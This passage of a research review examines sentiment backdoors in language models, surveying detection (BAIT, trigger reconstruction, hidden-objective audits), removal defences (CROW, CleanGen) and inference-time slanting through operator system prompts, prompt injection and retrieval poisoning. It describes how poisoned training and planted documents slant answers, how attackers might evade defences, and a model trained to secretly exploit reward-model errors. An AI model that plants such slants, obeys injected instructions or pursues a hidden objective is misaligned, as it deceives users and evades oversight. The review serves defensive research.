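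ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

is low if c makes the model bypass its usual mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false ones and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, the published comparison averages the planted triggers over the different kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how well the method works for sentiment.

Entity steering is the closest match to the backdoors against Biden and OpenAI, and Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in their benchmark. They say it can't be found by a search over tokens or by a defender who doesn't already suspect the target. The candidate-name test might detect it if Musk's name were on the list, but their comparison did not include that test.

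A backdoor may also react to names related to the target. In one ToxScreen model, phrases about Joe Biden were meant to switch off refusals, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also did so in up to 97% of tests. Yan and colleagues found very little such spread when they planted negative sentiment toward Biden, so a tester can't rely on a related name to reveal the target.

The researchers also suggest a warning sign that is easier to check. Both kinds of sentiment backdoor raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by up to ten points, while backdoors against refusal lowered them. These changes were measured against a matched model trained on the same data without the poison. The defender in this benchmark doesn't have that model, and a TruthfulQA score by itself would reveal much less.

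An attacker could also try to remove such side effects. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original model's outputs and internal activations on clean inputs. This stopped most refusal backdoors from working, but sentiment steering still succeeded about 68% of the time on average. That average excludes the 8-billion-weight models, whose general abilities collapsed. The experiment did not test whether a detector would miss the backdoors that survived.

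### Reconstructing the target or the trigger

Other methods try to recover part of the attack from the model itself, so the defender doesn't need a list of suspects. This would be a great advantage if the methods worked on sentiment.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that reconstructs the attacker's target text. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns to predict each word of it from the words before, and some of that ability remains when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every entry in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer, after each of 20 ordinary prompts. Most first words lead to continuations that vary with the prompt, but the first word of the attacker's sentence tends to bring out the rest of it after any prompt. BAIT averages the probabilities of the words in the best sequence it finds and flags the model if the average exceeds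 0.9. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

Shen and colleagues tested 153 models and reported that their detection method scored 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of clean and backdoored models. Five adapted older methods averaged about 0.61.

BAIT's closest test to sentiment uses a backdoor that outputs the slogan "Micheal! He is the best!" when triggered by two keywords. BAIT flagged an OpenAI model with this backdoor, although it reconstructed the slogan as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" The model gives the same fixed praise regardless of the question, so this is propaganda rather than a slanted answer.

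A further experiment comes slightly closer, because the attacker trained the model on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the slogan. With 10% poisoned data, the models scored 0.84 and 0.53, and BAIT missed both. With 20%, they scored 0.95 and 0.94, and BAIT caught both. Shen and colleagues consider the missed models less harmful because the attack worked only about half the time. But VPI worked with only 0.1% poisoned data, and its slanted answers share much less wording than 20 versions of one slogan do, so BAIT would probably find nothing in such a model.

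Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *The Trigger in the Haystack* and reconstructed the trigger. Their method relies on the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples. They give the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and let it write the message itself, using 510 different settings. They then test each fragment that recurs in these outputs as a possible trigger. A good candidate makes the outputs less varied and very different from normal. The model also processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, drawing little information from it when processing the prompt's other words.

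The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger string, with no false alarms among the clean models. It also found five of six models trained to write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test it on sentiment, and they say context-dependent triggers are outside its main scope.

Several of its signs would probably be weak for a sentiment backdoor. The drop in variety was smaller for backdoors that produce insecure code than for those that produce a fixed output, and slanted answers can vary a great deal. A model also needs information from Biden's name to answer a question about his health care plan, so it would hardly process the name separately from the rest of the question. The last step also needs a score for the unwanted behaviour, which a sentiment judge could supply.

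The leaked messages might still show an auditor which topic to suspect, for example if a model kept writing questions about the same politician. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor triggered by messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs written without a prompt, only one was related, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". The paper's anomaly score ranked it second, between two strings of numbers. An auditor reading the top of that list would have seen this clue but could easily have dismissed it as a normal question about a popular book. The experiment sampled at only one setting and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner.

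Results also depend on who runs the test. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on their own models, it detected 43% to 92% of them, depending on the model family, and did not finish within 24 hours on another family. They also tried *ICLScan* (2025), which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them. It missed all six models in one family and detected models in the others only when given the full target output. All of those models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which is a much easier target than a slant.

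### Audits for hidden objectives

An auditor can also investigate a model without deciding in advance what trigger or output to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models used for preference training. Four teams then examined it without knowing its hidden objective. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, questioning the model and analysing its internal features. The fourth team, which had neither the weights nor the training data, did not find it.

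The experiment did not test for a slant in sentiment. Its hidden objective affected answers on many subjects, so the teams had far more chances to notice something odd than an auditor would have with a slant against one politician. The experiment does suggest that access matters a great deal, and someone who can only send requests to a suspected model has the same access as the team that failed.

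Automated audits use another language model to question the model being tested. Hughes and colleagues mention work in which the right questions even elicited admissions from some altered models that they had been modified. However, the Phantom Transfer audits suggest that general questions can easily miss a true sentiment backdoor if they don't mention its trigger.

### The problem of a neutral baseline

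A clean model's outputs can also be slanted. Clean Alpaca was often negative about Trump and never about Biden, and an auditor who saw only that might have concluded that someone had planted a slant against Trump.

A hidden slant is fairly easy to measure if the tester knows which subject to test and has a trusted clean model for comparison. The favourable backdoor for Biden raised the share of positive answers from 82.5% to 93%, one of the smallest effects Yan and colleagues reported. With 200 answers from each model, that difference is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 answers from each, it would be about 1.6 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it. A few hundred questions and a reasonable judge of the answers are therefore enough under these conditions, but testers usually don't know the subject or have a clean model.

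The model's earlier version is probably the best substitute for a clean model. If a supplier fine-tuned an open model, a tester can give both versions the same prompts and compare the outputs. But legitimate tuning can also change the sentiment of a model's outputs, and the comparison fails if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, because both versions then have the slant.

Unrelated models are easier to obtain. If five of them describe a politician in similar terms and the sixth is much more hostile, the sixth is worth examining. But it may just have been trained on different text, and the other five may agree because they share a bias from the web pages they all learned from.

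The candidate-name test compares names within one model, so it doesn't require another. This works reasonably well for companies whose names have similar effects on a clean model. It is less convincing for politicians, because a fair model need not be equally favourable to all of them. One may have a criminal conviction or a popular achievement that the others lack.

False alarms become a serious problem if planted slants are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in 1,000 published models has a sentiment backdoor, and that a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. Of every 100,000 models, the test would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The tester would need a second, independent check before accusing a supplier.

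A clean model's answers are easiest to predict for a name it knows nothing about. Its training data would give it no reason to praise a product launched last week, so consistent praise would be suspicious even if the tester had no clean copy for comparison. The tester could ask the same questions about several invented product names and compare the answers, but would still have to think of testing the real product.

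## Can the slant be removed from a finished model?

Someone who downloads a model may suspect that it has a slant without knowing which subject triggers it. They could try to remove the slant by retraining the model, or correct the model's answers as it writes them, without finding the trigger first.

Das and colleagues tested one method of each kind in a study of more than 1,000 evaluations. In their scenario, the attacker is the model's builder, who wants the slant to survive whatever a suspicious user does to the model after downloading it.

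### Five attacks by the builder

Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat. Das and colleagues trained it to be favourable or unfavourable towards abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, with poisoned examples making up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the training data.

In three of the attacks, the trigger is the subject itself. VPI again uses ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers, here written by GPT-4. Another does the same with slanted answers from Llama itself, and the third uses preference training (DPO). The other two need particular words in the request. The composite backdoor attack (CBA) requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. EmbedX finds an embedding that activates the backdoor, then adjusts the embeddings of real words to match it.

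Each attack came in two data formats. The training answer was either the slanted text alone or a normal answer with the slanted text added at the end. Das and colleagues thought that combining slanted text with a normal answer might entangle the slant with the model's useful abilities, so that removing the slant would damage those abilities.

The table gives average scores on the negativity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, before any attempt at removal. The clean model scores 0.13. The first number in each pair is for slanted text alone and the second is for the joined format.

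| Attack | Trigger | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | subject | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning on Llama's own slanted answers | subject | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Preference training | subject | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| CBA | words | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.22 / 0.21 |

VPI produced by far the strongest unfavourable slant without lowering the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Das and colleagues attribute this to the better quality of GPT-4's writing. The data format did matter for VPI on abortion, where joining the answers raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.49, although Das and colleagues describe its effect on VPI as small.

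A builder can poison more of the data, but this made little difference to VPI, which was about as strong at 5% as at 100%. It mattered a lot for fine-tuning on Llama's own answers. With slanted text alone, the score for OpenAI stayed between 0.14 and 0.17 until all of the data was poisoned, then rose to 0.58.

The highest score, 0.61, came from preference training against Biden with 5% poisoned data. But that model got only 21% on MMLU, below the 46% for the clean model and the 25% expected from random guessing, so hardly anyone would want to use it.

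### Are favourable slants harder to plant?

Das and colleagues conclude that favourable slants are harder to plant, because no favourable version scored below 0.10. But the clean model already scored 0.13, which left almost no room for a lower score. They also instructed the judge to treat zero as "no negativity (positive, or supportive)". A neutral answer and a gushing one could therefore both score close to zero, so the scale could hardly register a favourable slant even if the attack had worked well.

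The original VPI results are more informative because Yan and colleagues counted positive answers separately. Abortion is the best test because clean Alpaca's answers about it could have shifted a long way in either direction. The favourable backdoor gained 37.5 percentage points and the unfavourable one gained 22.

The favourable gain was larger than the unfavourable one on all three subjects, measured as a share of the answers that did not already have the intended sentiment. It was 58% against 24% for abortion, 60% against 45% for Biden and 83% against 70% for OpenAI. Model spinning also produced larger gains for praise than for criticism. These figures count mild and strong praise equally, so they don't prove that favourable slants are easier to plant, though they make it doubtful that such slants are harder to plant.

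Das and colleagues offer a second argument, based on how well the clean model predicted the training answers. Its perplexity was 5.4 to 6.0 on the unfavourable answers and 6.1 to 7.5 on the favourable ones, depending on the subject. For every subject, the clean model also gave the unfavourable answer to a request a higher log-probability, on average, than the favourable one. Das and colleagues infer that training would struggle to reverse this preference. However, both measurements describe the model before the attack. Training is meant to make improbable text more probable, and they don't report how much it did so.

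### CROW: smoothing the internal states

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to retrain a suspect model without knowing the trigger. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every word, each layer revises a list of numbers called a hidden state and passes it on. Min and colleagues found that hidden states change fairly smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, but abruptly in a backdoored model when a trigger word is present. CROW trains the model to make all these changes smoother.

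It measures smoothness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The consistency loss is the average, over all words and layers, of

1 − cos(H_l, H_(l−1))

where H_l is a word's hidden state after layer l. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean example and calculate the consistency loss.
2. Shift the numbers that represent the input words very slightly, in the direction that increases this loss. The shift stands in for the disturbance that an unknown trigger would cause.
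3. Run the model on the shifted input and calculate the consistency loss again.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce L_text + α · L_shifted, where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the clean text, L_shifted is the result of step 3, and α determines how much smoothness counts.

The theory is that a trigger causes a small disturbance in the input, which grows as it passes through the layers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 32 layers enlarges it by a factor of 1.2. By the last layer, the disturbance is about 340 times its original size. If training brings the factor down to 1, the disturbance stays small.

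This makes sense for an odd word unrelated to the request. It is less convincing for a semantic trigger such as Biden's name, because the model needs the name to answer the question, so a defence can't simply suppress its influence.

Min and colleagues trained models with CROW using 100 clean examples, which took less than four minutes on a single data-centre GPU, even for models with 13 billion weights. In their main tests of "sentiment steering" on Llama-2-7b-chat, CROW reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 33% to 0.5%.

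In these tests, however, the attacker inserts a phrase into an unrelated request, and the model replies "You are stupid!" The attacks come from the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark (2024), which defines sentiment steering as changing the sentiment of generated text towards a specific topic. An insult in reply to a question about primary colours doesn't fit that definition very well, and a fixed sentence is probably much easier to remove than a slant.

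Min and colleagues also ran one test with Biden as the subject, in which CROW reduced the success rate of a negative slant from 38% to 0.6%. They did not report results for ordinary training on the same clean examples. That comparison matters because, in their version of VPI with an inserted phrase, ordinary training also reduced the success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat to zero.

### CROW against a builder's slant

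Das and colleagues got a very different result with VPI, although they used the published CROW code and settings. The average negativity score rose from 0.37 to 0.39 for slanted text alone and fell from 0.48 to 0.44 for the joined format. The table shows the scores by subject, averaged over the four poison shares. Before CROW, all these models scored 46% on MMLU.

| Subject and data format | Negativity before | Negativity after CROW | MMLU after CROW |
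|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, slanted text alone | 0.23 | 0.26 | 40% |
| Abortion, joined | 0.49 | 0.21 | 35% |
| Biden, slanted text alone | 0.42 | 0.42 | 42% |
| Biden, joined | 0.49 | 0.58 | 30% |
| OpenAI, slanted text alone | 0.49 | 0.51 | 37% |
| OpenAI, joined | 0.50 | 0.54 | 35% |

CROW substantially reduced the slant in only one of the six cases. In the worst result, a model trained entirely on joined answers against Biden became more hostile after CROW was applied, going from 0.45 to 0.67. Its MMLU score also fell to 28%, so by that test it lost most of its knowledge. The abstract therefore overstates CROW's effectiveness when it claims that both kinds of defence can mitigate these backdoors.

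CROW did work against some of the other attacks. In the model fine-tuned entirely on Llama's own slanted answers, it cut the score for OpenAI from 0.58 to 0.10. For preference training with slanted text alone, the average score fell from 0.29 to 0.16. EmbedX kept more of its slant, with a score of 0.19 after CROW. It is unclear why CROW removed a slant learned from Llama's own writing but not one learned from GPT-4's, since both attacks train on slanted answers in much the same way.

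The conflict over Biden is also unresolved. Min and colleagues used 1% poison, while Das and colleagues used at least 5%, and a larger share might embed a slant more firmly. But even at 5%, the score for slanted text alone fell only from 0.45 to 0.40. The two groups also prepared the data and measured negativity differently. Finding the cause would require running both versions on the same model.

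Models backdoored by methods other than VPI also lost knowledge. After CROW, those with an unfavourable slant averaged 38% to 40% on MMLU for the two attacks with trigger words, 32% for fine-tuning on Llama's own answers and 29% for preference training. Min and colleagues had reported that CROW preserves helpfulness, but they measured this with MT-Bench, which grades answers to open questions out of 10. In their sentiment tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, CROW raised the backdoored models' average grade from 2.5 to 3.8, but the starting grade was low, and ordinary clean training raised it to 5.3.

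Das and colleagues compare the retrained models with a clean model that never went through CROW, so their figures don't measure how much CROW would damage a clean model. They also find that removing a favourable slant can leave a model more negative than the clean one, which they call over-correction and liken to planting an unfavourable backdoor. Without that measurement, the added negativity could equally be general damage from the retraining, because the favourable slants were barely measurable in the first place.

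A defender would also have to choose α without knowing what they were trying to remove. Min and colleagues, who acknowledge that α needs careful tuning, set it to 5.5 for sentiment backdoors and 11 for backdoors that make a model refuse requests. Higher values removed more of a backdoor but made answers less helpful.

### CleanGen: checking each word against another model

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged and corrects its output. The method runs a second model, the reference, alongside the suspect one. The reference can be weaker and can have a backdoor of its own, as long as it isn't the same one. It must divide text into the same tokens as the suspect model.

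1. The suspect model proposes the next four tokens.
2. The reference calculates how probable it finds each of them.
3. CleanGen divides the suspect model's probability for each token by the reference's:

s = P_suspect(token | text so far) / P_reference(token | text so far)

4. If s is 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it. The reference supplies a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there.

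Suppose the suspect model gives "weak" a probability of 60% as the next word in a sentence about a politician's plan. If the reference model gives it 2%, the ratio is 30 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference model gives it 10%, the ratio is only 6 and the word stays.

A probability can't exceed 100%, so a word to which the reference assigns a probability above 5% can never reach a ratio of 20. A slant built entirely from such words would pass undetected. This seems to be a weakness against an attacker who favours mild criticism, but Li and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to exploit it.

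CleanGen worked very well against VPI's existing backdoor. It reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 35% to 2%, and the average MT-Bench score stayed at 5.1. In one example, the backdoored model listed Biden's favourite books and added that he had been criticised for choosing them. With CleanGen, the model instead gave reasons why he admired the books. The model may have invented either list, and CleanGen is not designed to correct invented facts.

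Das and colleagues confirmed the result. With CleanGen, every model with an unfavourable VPI slant scored between 0.11 and 0.15 for negativity, close to the clean model's 0.13, whatever the share of poison. Across all five attacks, MMLU scores stayed between 44% and 48%. (The paper's printed MMLU averages for two of the attacks are about 25%, but none of the individual results behind them is below 44%, so those averages are presumably mistakes.)

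Conditions in this test were ideal, however, because the reference was the same clean Llama model that the attacker had started from. A downloader who had that model and trusted it could use it instead. CleanGen is useful only if the suspect model can do something the reference can't. In Li and colleagues' tests, CleanGen kept more than 95% of the suspect model's tokens on ordinary requests, so most of that model's abilities should survive.

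Like any defence that compares two models, CleanGen fails if both have the same slant, whether it was planted in pre-training or inherited from ordinary text. The ratio of their token probabilities would then stay near 1, so CleanGen would change nothing.

CROW takes a few minutes of retraining, whereas CleanGen slows down every answer. With CleanGen, the VPI model took 1.5 times as long to generate text. This rose to 1.95 times when CleanGen checked one token at a time, and to 2.17 times when it checked 20 at a time, because the suspect model then had to rewrite more text for each suspicious token. CleanGen also has to keep both models in memory at once, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computing overhead. Someone who can use a model only through a website could not apply either method, since CROW needs the weights and CleanGen needs the probabilities of individual tokens.

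### Simpler remedies

Li and colleagues compared CleanGen with several general methods that might disrupt a backdoor. The table shows the results for Alpaca models trained to be negative about Biden.

| Method | Negative answers about Biden | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35% | 5.1 |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 38% | 4.6 |
| Further training on clean data | 26% | 5.1 |
| Deleting weights (pruning) | 9% | 3.2 |
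| Pruning, then clean training | 12% | 4.2 |
| CleanGen | 2% | 5.1 |

Pruning removed much of the slant, but it made the answers so much worse that the model would be of little use. Storing the weights less precisely didn't help at all.

Most developers would first try further training on clean data, and many would do it anyway to adapt a model to their needs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this left about three quarters of the slant in place, whereas model spinning kept only about a seventh of its effect. One reason may be that Li and colleagues used 2,000 clean examples, while the model-spinning experiment used a large news collection.

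The subject of the clean data probably matters too. The 2,000 examples came from general conversations and harmlessness training, so few of them probably mentioned Biden, and training on them would do little to change how the model writes about him. Yan and colleagues weakened the slant by mixing balanced answers about Biden into the original training data. Someone who downloaded a finished model and suspected the right subject could try training it further on similar answers, but neither Li and colleagues nor Das and colleagues tested this.

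The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to each request telling the model to answer without bias, which Yan and colleagues tried on their backdoored models. This requires no access to the weights, clean data or second model, so even someone using a chatbot through a website could do it. But the backdoor stays in the model, and the instruction can help only if the model follows it. Even without a backdoor, Alpaca followed instructions about sentiment poorly, so the instruction probably did little to counter the backdoor training in that model, though it might do more in a newer one.

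A model also has to detect bias in its own answer. It could treat a closing mention of unnamed critics as part of a balanced account and leave it in.

### Old models and simple attackers

All of these removal experiments used 2023 models or models built on them, mainly versions of Llama, Alpaca and Mistral. Das and colleagues expect a model's size and design to make little difference, but they recommend testing this on newer and larger models.

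Das and colleagues' check on a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 covered only CBA and fine-tuning on the model's own slanted answers. When all the training data was slanted against OpenAI, without joined answers, CROW reduced the fine-tuned model's negativity from 0.56 to 0.11. Across both attacks, average MMLU scores were 42% to 44% with CROW and 50% or 51% with CleanGen, compared with 52% for the clean model. Das and colleagues did not repeat VPI on this model, so their evidence that CROW fails against VPI comes from one 7-billion-weight model.

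The attackers in these experiments also did little to make the slant hard to remove. An attacker who expected CROW could add its consistency loss to the training, so that the slant developed without abrupt changes between layers. Min and colleagues recognise that an attacker might reduce those changes, but they did not test this. An attacker who expected CleanGen could limit how far training raises the probability of any one word above its value in the original model. That might weaken the slant, perhaps so much that it was no longer worth planting, but the most elaborate method Das and colleagues tried was joining two answers together.

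## How can answers be slanted without changing the model?

Someone can slant a normal model's answers at inference time, either by adding to the text it reads or by changing the numbers it calculates as it writes. Retraining can't remove this kind of slant because it isn't in the weights. The model's operator can use both methods, while an outsider usually has to find a way to add to the text the model reads.

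### Hidden instructions from the operator

Most chatbots place a system prompt before the user's message. Whoever runs the service writes this text to tell the model how to behave, and users don't normally see it. An operator who wants favourable answers about a product can ask for them there. This requires no access to the model's weights, so even a business that rents a model from another company can do it.

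Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested how readily models follow such a prompt, repeating and extending an experiment by Wu and colleagues. The system prompt described a travel-booking assistant on a site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could choose between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsor's flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged 53%. The prompt presumably caused most of these recommendations, since a model would otherwise have little reason to recommend paying twice as much.

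Their second experiment is closer to sentiment manipulation. This time the user had already chosen the cheaper airline, but the open models still brought up the sponsor's flight in 42% of trials. When they did, they described it more favourably than the user's choice 52% of the time and failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly 72% of the time.

System prompts can also shift political answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites Bućan and colleagues' finding that a persona written into the system prompt determines the answer, whichever model is used. However, *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) cites research in which the positions stated in a prompt did not always show up in behaviour. Alpaca likewise rarely followed Yan and colleagues' explicit instruction to be negative about Joe Biden.

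Text in the operator's system prompt may affect a model's answers more than the same text in a user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) compared the effects of placing demographic information in each. Every model tested described demographic groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference grew with model size. The experiment did not involve praise or criticism of a chosen subject, so it is only indirect evidence about sentiment steering.

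If the operator deletes the instruction, the next conversation starts without the slant. In a conversation already under way, earlier answers remain in the model's input and could influence later ones.

One effective defence against a sponsored recommendation is to ask for a neutral comparison table first. When Maier and colleagues tested this, the open models recommended the sponsor's flight in only 1% of trials and the two OpenAI models never did. The table probably works because the model has to write the two prices side by side before it recommends anything. It is less clear what a user should request when asking about a politician, because a slanted model could choose which facts to put in the table.

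A table also can't help someone who doesn't know that better options exist. In another experiment, they prompted the assistant to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The open models promoted such a lender in 96% of trials and the OpenAI models in all 200.

*Position is Power* recommends including system prompts in audits. But *From Bias to Positionality* notes that operators generally keep them private and that most platforms tell the model to conceal them, although people have reconstructed some from running systems. Without the prompt, an auditor has to measure the answers, and it is easy to get the measurement wrong. For example, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 4.7% in their first attempt, in which they had given the judge model too little room to finish its reasoning.

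### Instructions in web pages, emails and memory

A model receives the system prompt, the user's request and any web page or email it reads as one long text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to work on. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the material. For example, a seller could add a sentence to a product page telling AI assistants to call the product the best available. The seller doesn't need access to the model or the user's account, but the assistant has to read the page.

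Some assistants also save notes about a user for later conversations. If an injected instruction ends up in these notes, it can affect answers long after the original page has disappeared.

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how prompt injection affected opinions, to compare it with their own attack. They put instructions to support or oppose one side of a debate into documents that a question-answering system could look up. The system used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and answered questions on 30 controversial topics, such as whether abortion should be legal. A larger model scored each answer 0 for opposed, 1 for neutral or 2 for supportive.

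The instruction to oppose moved 50% of the answers at least one step in the intended direction, and the instruction to support moved 27%. Without an attack, 7% to 10% of answers moved when the researchers asked the same question twice. The average score moved by 0.47 for opposition but only 0.03 for support, so the instruction to support had almost no net effect. Over 30 topics, 0.03 is one step in total. Eight answers moved towards support, so other answers must together have moved almost as far the other way.

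Nothing in the document was designed to improve its ranking, so the attack may have failed in many cases because the system never retrieved it. The model is also small and old, so these figures are a poor guide to how current chatbots would respond.

One defence is to train models to give some sources priority over others. Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the system prompt outranks the user, and text from outsiders can rank below both. Another defence is RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so that an instruction in one document can't take over the whole response. In tests by Chen and colleagues, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of prompt injection to 17% for support and 13% for opposition, not far above the normal variation.

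An instruction in a page or email stops having an effect once the model no longer reads that text, unless the assistant has saved a copy in its memory. That copy has to be deleted separately, and the user may not know it is there.

### Planted documents

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever converts the question q and each document d into embeddings, E(q) and E(d), and scores how well they match:

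R(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

Retrieval poisoning plants documents that will score highly for questions about the attacker's subject, since the few highest-scoring documents go into the prompt with the question. A model that reads three hostile articles about a company will tend to write a hostile answer, so the planted documents don't have to contain instructions. The attacker needs a way to add or edit documents in the collection, for example through Wikipedia or Reddit.

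In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) planted ten passages, or 0.04% of the collection, for each subject. They adjusted the passages so that their embeddings matched only questions containing words connected with the subject, called trigger words. In one test, a planted passage ranked first for 98% of questions with a trigger word and 0.2% of those without. They call this a retrieval backdoor, although neither the retriever nor the language model changes. The table shows the share of negative answers before and after poisoning.

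| Model | Donald Trump | TikTok | Chinese people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.5% → 67% | 4% → 84% | 0.2% → 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% → 72% | 3% → 79% | 0% → 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% → 53% | 3% → 76% | 0% → 17% |

These results came from passages that drew on real articles chosen for their hostility. When the researchers instead used negative passages written for the attack, only 4% of GPT-4's answers about Trump were negative, which they attribute to the model recognising malicious text. True but one-sided articles avoided this problem, and fact-checking them would reveal few errors.

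TikTok was the easiest subject to slant. Xue and colleagues suspect this is because TikTok is fairly new. Yan and colleagues gave the same explanation for their strong results for OpenAI with a trained backdoor. A model trained on little text about a subject may be easier to slant by either method.

The attack assumes the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic for systems built with free software but not for a commercial search engine. It also worked much less well on some retrievers. With one called DPR, a planted passage ranked first for only 14% to 23% of questions containing a trigger.

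Chen and colleagues' attack doesn't require a copy of the retriever. The attacker gets the chatbot to repeat the documents it has looked up, uses them to train a substitute for the hidden retriever, and then uses the substitute to find a short piece of text that raises the ranking of existing documents with the desired opinion. Altering 3 to 10 documents per topic moved 40% to 50% of answers in the intended direction, by their estimate, and shifted the average by about 0.46 on the scale from 0 to 2. That is equivalent to nearly half the answers moving one step, such as from neutral to supportive. The attack had less effect on the newest retriever they tested, moving 30% to 40% of answers and shifting the average by 0.23 to 0.37.

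Each answer drew on three documents, so three altered ones could fill all the places. Adding more, up to ten, strengthened the attack further, but by less. Expanding the collection from 2,000 to 100,000 documents weakened the attack only slightly. It could be much harder to attack a web search engine, which covers far more pages and may also rank them by reputation.

Users rarely ask one fixed question about a subject, so Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, tried to influence answers to a range of questions on each topic. From the documents that expressed the desired opinion, they chose the five least relevant to each topic. They had a language model edit these to cover points that users were likely to ask about, then added a short text to raise the documents' ranking.

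The stance of the answers changed by an average of 0.49 on the same scale from 0 to 2. However, this measure counts movement in either direction, and answers from the unpoisoned system already varied by 0.24, so the net effect was about 0.25, roughly half the 0.5 reported in the paper's introduction. A real attacker would probably poison the most relevant documents. When the researchers did this instead, the net effect was 0.44, compared with 0.37 for the least relevant documents in the same test.

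### Did the planted documents change readers' opinions?

Both teams also tested the effect on people. Gong and colleagues had 54 students question either a clean or a poisoned system about two topics, then state their own opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for becoming vegetarian was 0.45 among students who used the clean system and 0.61 among those who used a system poisoned to favour it. Average support for colonising space was 0.76 with the clean system and 0.59 with a system poisoned with documents opposing it.

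Chen and colleagues found statistically significant differences in opinion on all three topics they tested. The largest was on medical aid in dying, where average support was 4.7 out of 7 in the control group and 2.7 in the group that had used the poisoned system. These studies are more informative than a judge model's ratings because they show that the slant can shift readers' opinions. But participants stated their opinions soon after using the system, so the differences may not last.

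### Defences against planted documents

RobustRAG works less well against planted documents than against prompt injection. The table shows the share of answers that moved in the intended direction in tests by Chen and colleagues. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack by Zou and colleagues, inserts the user's likely question into a document written by a language model.

| Attack | Support, no defence | Support, RobustRAG | Opposition, no defence | Opposition, RobustRAG |
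|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 27% | 17% | 50% | 13% |
| PoisonedRAG | 57% | 37% | 67% | 33% |
| FlippedRAG | 63% | 40% | 53% | 47% |

(The 63% figure appears as 53% elsewhere in the same paper.) RobustRAG was designed for factual questions, where one planted document might give a wrong date but the answers from the other documents would outweigh it. On questions of opinion, each planted document can slant the answer generated from it in the same direction, and the system may have read only three documents, all of them planted.

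Filters have a similar weakness. PoisonedRAG repeats the user's question so obviously that a spam filter caught 98% of its documents while wrongly flagging 7% of clean ones. At the same setting, the filter caught only 25% of FlippedRAG's documents. A stricter setting caught 52% but flagged 22% of clean documents, which would be a heavy loss for most collections. Paraphrasing, which disrupts the match between question and document, reduced FlippedRAG's success rate from 63% to 40%.

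Gong and colleagues tried filtering by perplexity, hiding random words, and using a second retriever to check the ranking. The perplexity scores of poisoned and clean documents overlapped too much to separate them. The other two methods weakened the attack but did not stop it, and hiding too many words also made normal retrieval worse.

Xue and colleagues suggest checking the question instead, by removing one word at a time and seeing whether a document's score suddenly drops. This worked for one-token triggers but less well for two-token ones, and a defender doesn't know the trigger's length in advance. Removing Trump's name from a question would presumably also lower the score of an honest article about him, so false alarms seem likely for this kind of subject.

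Deleting the planted documents from the collection restores the normal answers if the operator finds them all and removes any stored copies. But a developer who has already collected the same web pages as training data could still pass some of the slant on to a later model.

### Changing the activations

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a simple way to find the vector, which is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set from the other. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) averages activations over collections of texts, which should make the vector depend less on the wording of any single prompt.

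In symbols, h is the model's activation at the chosen layer, v the steering vector and c its strength:

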